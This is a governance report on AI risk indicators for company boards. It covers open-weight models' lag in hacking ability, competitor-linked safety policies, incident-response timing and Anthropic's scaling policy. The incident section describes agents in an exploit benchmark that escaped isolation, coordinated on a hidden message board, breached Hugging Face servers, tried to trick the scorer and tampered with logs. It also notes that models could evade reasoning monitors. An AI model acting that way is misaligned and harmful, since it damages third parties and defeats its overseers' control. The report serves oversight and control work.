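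To test hacking ability, AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched those released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. Three months after AISI's July study, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the next version, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's hacking index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

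The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models on a public index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
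| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release, but only because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The board should therefore see the lag at the latest release as well as today's figure, or it may think that closed models are pulling ahead.

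A lag in months also doesn't show the size of the gap in ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated 32-step network attack. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, which Astra later saturated, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models at the time did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten small, badly defended organisations.

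All of these lags are between open-weight models and closed models that outsiders can test. A developer deciding whether to release a stronger model should instead measure how far open-weight models lag behind that model.

### Why hacking and biology need separate readings

An open-weight model's lag behind closed models in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in a particular dangerous capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so it was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, although its figures cover different models and months.

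Developers can also change one ability without changing the others much. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It announced the new model two months after the old one, so a company that checked open-weight models twice a year could have missed the change. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model is therefore probably further behind in hacking than one would expect from its general score, unless someone restores the ability with more training.

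The lag can even differ between finding software flaws and exploiting them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding flaws. But on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. An attacker needs both skills, so the board should see both results.

No evaluator appears to have published a comparable lag for biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models did, which reflects its safeguards more than its ability. General science scores are also of little use for estimating the lag. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the graduate-level science test GPQA and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored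 90.9%, but both have nearly saturated the test. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

A developer can fill this gap by running its own biology tests on each leading open-weight model soon after release. It should remove the model's refusals first, because attackers can do the same. Until it has a result, it shouldn't assume that the open-weight model matches its own models or that it is well behind them.

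### What attackers do with open-weight models

Little public evidence shows which attackers use open-weight models or how much those models help them. There is stronger evidence that the models could help. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous hacking against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. But Booz Allen sells cyber services, and an autonomous attack doesn't have to involve an open-weight model.

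*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was about as dangerous as Mythos, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released. A wave of disclosed software flaws and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that attackers have become more dangerous, that defenders are finding more flaws, or both.

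The lack of evidence is weak reassurance because, although a developer can investigate misuse on its own platform, nobody can monitor a model that runs on an attacker's machines. Companies could ask the firms and agencies that investigate break-ins how often they find signs of AI use, and whether they can identify the model. That would be a lagging indicator with many gaps, but even one confirmed case could show that attackers have a new method.

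Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the breach by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different organisations, so counting attacks alone wouldn't show whether an open release did more harm than good.

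### What Anthropic and OpenAI may do when others catch up

Anthropic's 2026 policy allows the company to cite other developers' models when deciding whether to proceed. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

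A lower threshold triggers additional disclosure. If Anthropic judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

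This is a good escalation rule, but the policy doesn't define "major", and the executives whose decision is in question approve the report first. A board could ask whether the company would have gone ahead if no competitor had a comparable model. If the answer is no, marginal risk played a major role. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, and the policy also doesn't specify whether a launch between reports must wait for the board.

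Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
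| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a lead in hacking or biology alone would not trigger the first commitment. The first two commitments also leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

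OpenAI's clause, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguard requirements if another company has verifiably released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions set more requirements for the decision itself than Anthropic's approval rule does, but OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision.

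In mid-2025, Google's framework allowed weaker security for a model that was not meaningfully different from widely available ones, provided the available models had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm. Open-weight models can easily meet this condition, because their contribution to harm is hard to demonstrate when nobody can trace it.

### Fixed or marginal standards

Supporters of competitor-linked rules argue that a fixed standard can fail even if a company keeps to it. Anthropic says it dropped unconditional commitments because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The forum adds that a company may be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide rules. According to The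 Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open-weight models.

The argument assumes that a pause at one company wouldn't slow the others, which is only partly true. Some developers have trained their models on Claude's answers, so releasing a stronger model can help competitors catch up. Anthropic could then cite a competitor's progress that its own release had helped produce.

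The forum calls the main danger of marginal standards "risk creep". Suppose each company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by less than 10%. If ten releases each raise it by 5%, all ten pass, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the limit were measured from the original level, the second release would already exceed it.

I think a company needs both a fixed baseline and a marginal one, for different decisions. The fixed baseline should determine whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons does roughly this, since it compares a team using the model with one that has only the AI of 2023. The marginal baseline can inform how the company responds, but it shouldn't lower the danger rating, because the company's model is still dangerous even if an open-weight model gives novices the same help with a weapon.

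### Readings that tighten safeguards and readings that relax them

Outside readings should be grounds for strengthening safeguards as well as relaxing them. If the only rule is that a company may do less when competitors do less, its standards can only fall. The limits and deadlines below are judgements.

| Reading | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest credible lag in hacking or biology is under 6 months | Vetted defenders get early access to the newest model, and staff update the risk model within 10 working days | Head of safeguards |
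| No other available model has the dangerous ability | The strictest safeguards apply, and nobody may cite marginal risk | Automatic |
| Investigators confirm serious harm through an outside model | Testers try the same method on the company's models within 5 working days | Head of safeguards |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | The company matches it within 90 days or explains to the board why not | Chief executive |
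| Two independent evaluators find open-weight parity in the same ability, using non-public tests | Executives may propose weaker safeguards for that ability only, for at most 6 months | Board's safety committee |

AISI's lower figure of four months would have met the threshold in the first row in July 2026. For biology, "early access" should mean help with detection and vaccines, not general access to weapons knowledge.

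Staff can tighten safeguards on one credible estimate, but relaxing them requires two evaluators and the board. Relaxing is harder because an unnecessary safeguard inconveniences customers only until the company removes it, while an attack that a missing safeguard would have stopped can't be undone. For the same reason, the company should assume the shortest plausible lag between its own models and open-weight ones when it prepares defenders, and the longest when it claims that open-weight models have caught up.

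GLM-5.2 is an example of how the last row would apply. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on short tasks, but on long network attacks it found GLM-5.2 similar only to the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, but a company that wants to relax its safeguards should still have to use that result. The rule would not have allowed any change, because CAISI's hacking tests were public. If both evaluators had gotten these results on non-public tests, Anthropic could have proposed weaker hacking safeguards for Opus 4.5, but not for Opus 4.6 or anything newer.

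The committee would still have to ask how many attackers the old safeguards were stopping. Price probably doesn't keep many of them away from open-weight models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attack run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. But some people who would misuse a convenient product, like the 10 groups in the opening example, might never set up an alternative.

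The company should also add the estimated risk of each approved change to a running total, measured from a fixed year, and allow no further relaxation once the total reaches a limit set by the board. This would stop one company from gradually taking on more and more risk through small exceptions, but only a shared limit or a regulator could stop ten companies from each using up a separate allowance.

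## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: whether alarms and reviews are fast enough

Open-weight models catch up over months, so a company that checks them after each release will usually notice in time, but a model running inside the company can do damage within days. During an OpenAI test, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI did not connect it to its models until July 20. By then OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for almost eight weeks.

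### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents behind the break-in ran on an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in customer products, as it does when it measures hacking ability.

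The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for the answers elsewhere. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, left messages for one another on an internal service and reached the internet. Some guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. OpenAI later reported that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

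Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in the week of July 7 to 13. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, although OpenAI's version didn't run the check they were trying to get past.

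Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the message board's significance |
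| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the internal service | Staff took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
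| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to OpenAI's own agents | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, and the company went public on July 21 |

The June 27 alert is the most troubling entry. Two weeks before the break-in, responders correctly traced the alert to the test that had set it off, but they let the test continue. A faster alarm would have helped only if it had changed that decision.

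The decision to restart on July 7 was probably the most damaging one. The repairs had removed the message board by accident, but the leaders of the response didn't understand what the agents had been using it for. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and soon built a new board. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also had evidence it could have turned into leading indicators. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, probed the limits of their tools and sent one another unauthorised messages. A weekly chart of how often agents did these things could have shown the problem before the ExploitGym runs began.

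A simpler indicator is the number of tasks that no model has solved. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing these tasks would make the test safer but easier to saturate. The company could instead keep them, reward agents for reporting that they are stuck, and monitor runs on these tasks most closely.

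### Why nobody was monitoring the test

OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. It ran them on many training runs and on most of the coding work that staff did with the models, because it considered those uses the riskiest. In the ExploitGym evaluations, a model that was good at hacking ran without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI didn't use the monitors.

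A hacking test is risky because it asks a model to attack things and needs the model at full strength. The choice to run it without monitors is still understandable, because people tend to think of a test as a way of finding danger, so it seems less dangerous than a product with millions of users. But the monitors could have run without affecting the scores, because reading a model's reasoning doesn't stop it from doing anything.

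OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitoring methods in its review, and the next incident may look different. But the agents discussed their plans so openly that flagging them would not have required much hindsight. One wrote that the group was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token".

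*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts put more weight on basic security controls, which they say could have prevented many such incidents. The experts have a point, because an alarm is needed only after a barrier has failed. But these agents found previously unknown flaws, so the company needed both basic controls and alarms.

### The pause and the test that followed

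OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20 but took longer to stop the research model everywhere. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work with its model family, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. A company can't promise to stop a model within an hour if it needs nine days to find every running copy.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, since it was also preparing for Astra's possible Critical rating. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of how the company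 responds to an incident alone.

Several safety experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the break-in already appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights but never publicly rated it Critical. Astra became the first model to receive that rating.

On September 1, OpenAI reported results from a new test it built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI placed forbidden targets in a simulated version of the test environment and checked whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without production safeguards blocking them, so the figures don't measure how often customers would see such behaviour.

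The improvement is large, but the zero needs the same caution as a bypass rate of zero, because OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 36 attempts among 1,200 agents. In July, one agent's discovery was often enough to help the rest. A different research model from Astra's family, which OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, also took part in the July attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

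Two days later, OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a different figure for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting 48% on what appears to be the same test. Astra is far better on either figure, but a director who saw both should ask what had changed.

### Thirty minutes to alert and thirty to decide

In August OpenAI introduced an escalation rule for its research systems. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity.

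If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof, as the "cannot rule out" trigger for Astra does, so it would have favoured stopping the run on June 27. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

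The full hour is a target, and it starts only when a monitor detects something, so a day of undetected activity followed by a prompt alert would count as a success. OpenAI also wrote in August that staff were "expected" to pause, and it was still building a system to end a run if nobody answered the page. The board should therefore see the time from the first suspicious action to the stop, which investigators can reconstruct from the logs.

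Monitors can also miss things. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade the reasoning monitors when testers told them to try.

The monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run models, including during training and tests). If a company monitored half of its inference, the extra compute would be 10% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say what share it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate its total. The extra compute gives managers an obvious reason to leave some work unmonitored, so a board should track the share of tool-using runs that the monitors cover, with a list of the exceptions, which in June would have included ExploitGym.

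### What OpenAI added in November

The rule had its first serious public test on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety document, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.

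The alert came well within the target time, but staff were slow to stop the run. If OpenAI classed this as a critical alert, staff should have paused the run about 45 minutes after the behaviour began. They paused it more than an hour and a half later than that, though the agent did little harm in that time. OpenAI's longer-term response was stricter. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent blocks.

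The November document describes changes that address this delay. If the monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, the system now automatically stops the work and pages the security team. Staff can also stop models from a central system called Control Room, which cuts off their output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

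These are improvements on July, when staff spent nine days finding copies of one model. But the 35 seconds start only after someone has given the order. On September 20, a faster switch would have saved at most a few minutes unless it had also shortened the decision. The automatic stop matters more because, in the most clear-cut cases, it doesn't wait for anyone to decide.

Automatic stops are harder to justify when the signal is ambiguous. A model that reaches the internet from a closed environment has plainly crossed a boundary, but a model that reads an unusual file may only be carrying out its assigned task. OpenAI still relies on people to judge ambiguous cases, and half an hour may be too long. In July, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline on the message board, and the second agent went ahead despite its earlier doubts.

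### From half an hour to half a year

Developers and regulators use clocks that differ by a factor of several thousand:

| Process | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitors issue an alert | 30 minutes (target) |
| OpenAI's staff dismiss a critical alert or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| SB 53 report when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| First report under the EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
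| Report under New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| SB 53 report of other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of misaligned behaviour | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| Anthropic's off-cycle risk analyses | 30 days |
| Anthropic's regular Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months |
| Ordinary reports to a board | A quarter |

The longer periods suit questions that take time to answer. A good analysis of whether a model could help with biological weapons takes weeks, and a quarterly report can show a trend that isn't visible in a daily one. The longer periods are dangerous when a company uses them for urgent matters. An agent that escaped the day after a quarterly meeting could have been loose for three months before the next one.

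The legal deadlines would have made little difference to the break-in, because they generally run from when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and went public on July 21, which would have met even a two-day deadline. The agents had finished a week earlier. A reporting law can help other companies prepare for a similar attack, but it doesn't help the first company detect the attack sooner.

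It is also debatable whether SB 53 would cover such a case. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt here. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to produce hacking, but some agents also tried to tamper with their logs, so a lawyer could argue either side. A company therefore shouldn't wait for a legal definition before deciding whether to tell its board.

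New York's shorter deadline is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU code sets deadlines by type of harm, giving companies that have signed it 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. This is better than a single deadline, though severity is often unclear in the first few days.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets voluntary targets that also depend on when the count starts. The target is 6 business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for cases that need a minor investigation. The company published six cases along with the targets on September 16, and Fried and Sabin reported that the earliest dated from the previous October. Any employee can propose a case for disclosure and, if reviewers overrule them, take it to senior leaders. A board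 could add the age of the oldest undisclosed case to its dashboard, since the targets don't cover it.

### How much warning a slow process needs

A capability threshold poses a different timing problem from an attack in progress, because the company needs its safeguards in place before the model reaches the limit. The slower its tests and reviews, the further below that limit it has to set its trigger level.

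Suppose a model scores just below the trigger level today. The company won't know that it has crossed until the next test, and by then it may have been improving for the whole interval. Reviewers need time to decide what the score means, and engineers need time to build the safeguards. If development continues, the model improves during those stages too. The gap between the trigger level and the limit must cover all of this:

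early-warning margin = rate of progress × (test interval + review time + time to build safeguards)

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can illustrate the size of the gap. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. If a company tests every three months, takes one month to review the result and needs two months to build safeguards, the total is six months. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 7 points in that time, so the margin is about 7 points.

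The index measures general ability, and nobody has established that any particular score makes a model dangerous, so it is not a risk threshold. A company would have to repeat the calculation with its own tests of hacking or biology and add an allowance for chance error in the scores.

The average rate can also be misleading because progress comes in jumps. In November 2026, a single release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, raised the record from 169 to 174, which would have used up 5 points of the 7-point margin at once. At the average pace, the remaining 2 points would last less than two months, but the company in the example would still need three months to review the result and build the safeguards.

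The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, had come out about two months earlier, so the record was rising at roughly 27 points a year. That rate is reasonable for a cautious plan, although two releases from different companies don't establish a new trend.

| Test interval | Review | Building safeguards | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 27 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months, for the next board meeting | 2 months | 9.3 | 18 |
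| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 7 | 13.5 |
| 1 month | 1 week | 2 months | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 month | 1 week | None, because they already exist | 1.5 | 2.8 |

A company that waits for a quarterly meeting loses a couple of points in the slower case and 4.5 in the faster one. Once it tests monthly and reviews within a week, building the safeguards takes up most of the remaining time. The best way to shorten that time is to build the safeguards before a test shows they are needed, although some of that work will turn out to be unnecessary.

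If the margin runs out, the company can still pause, which stops progress on its own models while the engineers catch up. OpenAI did roughly this in the summer of 2026. It took 25 days from its first warning about Astra to its finding that the safeguards were sufficient, and 39 days from linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident to restarting the largest run. OpenAI had moved staff from other work, so these figures are not a good estimate of how long building safeguards normally takes.

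The same reasoning applies to an attack, but on a scale of hours rather than months. In July, about three and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the moment they first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Stopping them before that point required detection, decision and shutdown to take less than three and a half days in total. OpenAI's one-hour target is well within that limit, but the next group of agents may need only a few hours.

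### Who should be able to stop a run

A board cannot make a decision within 30 minutes of an alert at night. OpenAI's usual decision process, which runs from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, can settle whether to release a model, but it is also much too slow when an agent is already attacking someone. The people on call therefore need the authority to stop a run without asking for approval.

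The main argument against delegation is that mistakes waste run time. Suppose the monitors send one false critical alert a week about a large run, and each leads to a four-hour pause. The run loses 4 of its 168 hours, or 2.4%, which is small next to a 20% overhead for monitoring. Ten false alerts a week would take 24%. Staff would soon dismiss alerts without reading them, and managers would press for less sensitive monitors. The company should count the false alerts and fix the monitors when there are too many, without making it harder for staff to stop a run.

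Authority to stop the evaluation wouldn't have been enough on its own in June, because the staff who received the June 27 alert advised against stopping it. OpenAI hasn't said whether they had that authority. An engineer may hesitate to interrupt an expensive run on a suspicion, especially if a senior colleague owns the run. The 30-minute rule makes interrupting it easier because the engineer is following an instruction. The company should also promise in writing that nobody will be penalized for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

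Restarting a system should take longer than pausing it, because a mistaken restart can do irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken pause wastes only some hours of computing. OpenAI plans to specify who can stop a system after an incident and who can approve restoring it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

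The rule below divides the decisions by how easily someone can reverse them. Its deadlines are judgements, apart from the 30 minutes.

| Decision | Who makes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run after a critical alert | Anyone on call, or the system if nobody has dismissed the alert | 30 minutes |
| Extend the pause to similar runs | Head of security | 4 hours |
| Tell the chief executive and the board's safety committee that a model has broken out of its test environment | Head of security | 24 hours |
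| Restart after a confirmed breakout | Head of security and a safety lead from outside the project, with a written account of the cause | None |
| Restart after a model has entered someone else's systems | The board's safety committee | None, but the committee meets within 5 working days |
| Exempt a kind of work from monitoring | The board's safety committee | Before the change |

Under this rule, responders would have stopped the run on June 27, and the directors would have heard by June 28, almost two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the board's committee on its new controls but didn't say when the committee first heard of the agents' behaviour.

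The tests could not have resumed on July 7 without a written account of what had happened. That account would have had to include an explanation of the message board, which responders had already found on June 27. Finding the explanation might have taken a week or two and delayed research on several models. It would also have been difficult, because the people who saw the first signs in May worked on a different team from the people who repaired the service in July.

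A board should know whether staff can stop a run quickly, though it doesn't need to approve each stop. The company can stage a breakout without warning the people on call, perhaps once a month and sometimes at night, and record how long they take to end the run. If the median is 20 minutes but one drill takes five hours, the directors should ask why that drill took so long.

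## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: fixed triggers or judgement

A company using pre-committed escalation decides how it will respond before it sees a reading. For example, an engineer might have to stop a run unless somebody dismisses the alert within 30 minutes. Under discretionary escalation, decision-makers see the reading first and then choose what to do. The choice between the two matters most when stopping is expensive, such as when a company has to decide whether to keep training more capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used both approaches. It began in 2023 with a promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready, but since February 2026 it has relied mainly on public goals, risk reports and written arguments.

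### How the promise to pause changed

The 2023 policy consisted mostly of if-then commitments. Anthropic described levels of dangerous ability in advance and matched each with a set of safeguards. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to delay training or release until they were. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels".

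The promise had exceptions from the start, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund traced in an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

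The October 2024 version also loosened the "if" half of the commitments. Instead of specifying its tests in advance, Anthropic now required a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also turned one limit into a trigger level. A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help had automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that the level it had first chosen didn't justify them, so reaching it would now only start further testing and faster preparation.

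Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed most of the fixed responses to the policy's triggers. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risk acceptable. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and publicly grades its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. It must also explain in regular Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. For the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

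GovAI points out that before this change, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic didn't weaken the safeguards it already had.

### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI that automates AI research shows why Anthropic found fixed triggers hard to keep. The company rewrote it repeatedly in less than two years:

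| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and one that dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capability |
| February 2026 | One level: a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same idea, now clearly about the pace of AI progress and not the productivity of researchers |
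| July 2026 | A doubled pace that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

Under the March 2025 version, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case if a model crossed the lower level. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 dropped the lower level two weeks later.

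The timing looks bad because Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were getting close to it. In its defence, the company had already stopped relying on the threshold alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

Version 3.4 of the policy, the newest, took effect on July 8, 2026. Either of two findings now crosses the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For example, if the staff cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would cross the threshold.

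The second finding is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

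The July revision added the last condition. Suppose research has become harder and would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools double that, so the pace looks normal even though half of it depends on AI. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. That is a fair reason to expect no runaway acceleration yet. But the company would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump if the causes of the slowdown went away.

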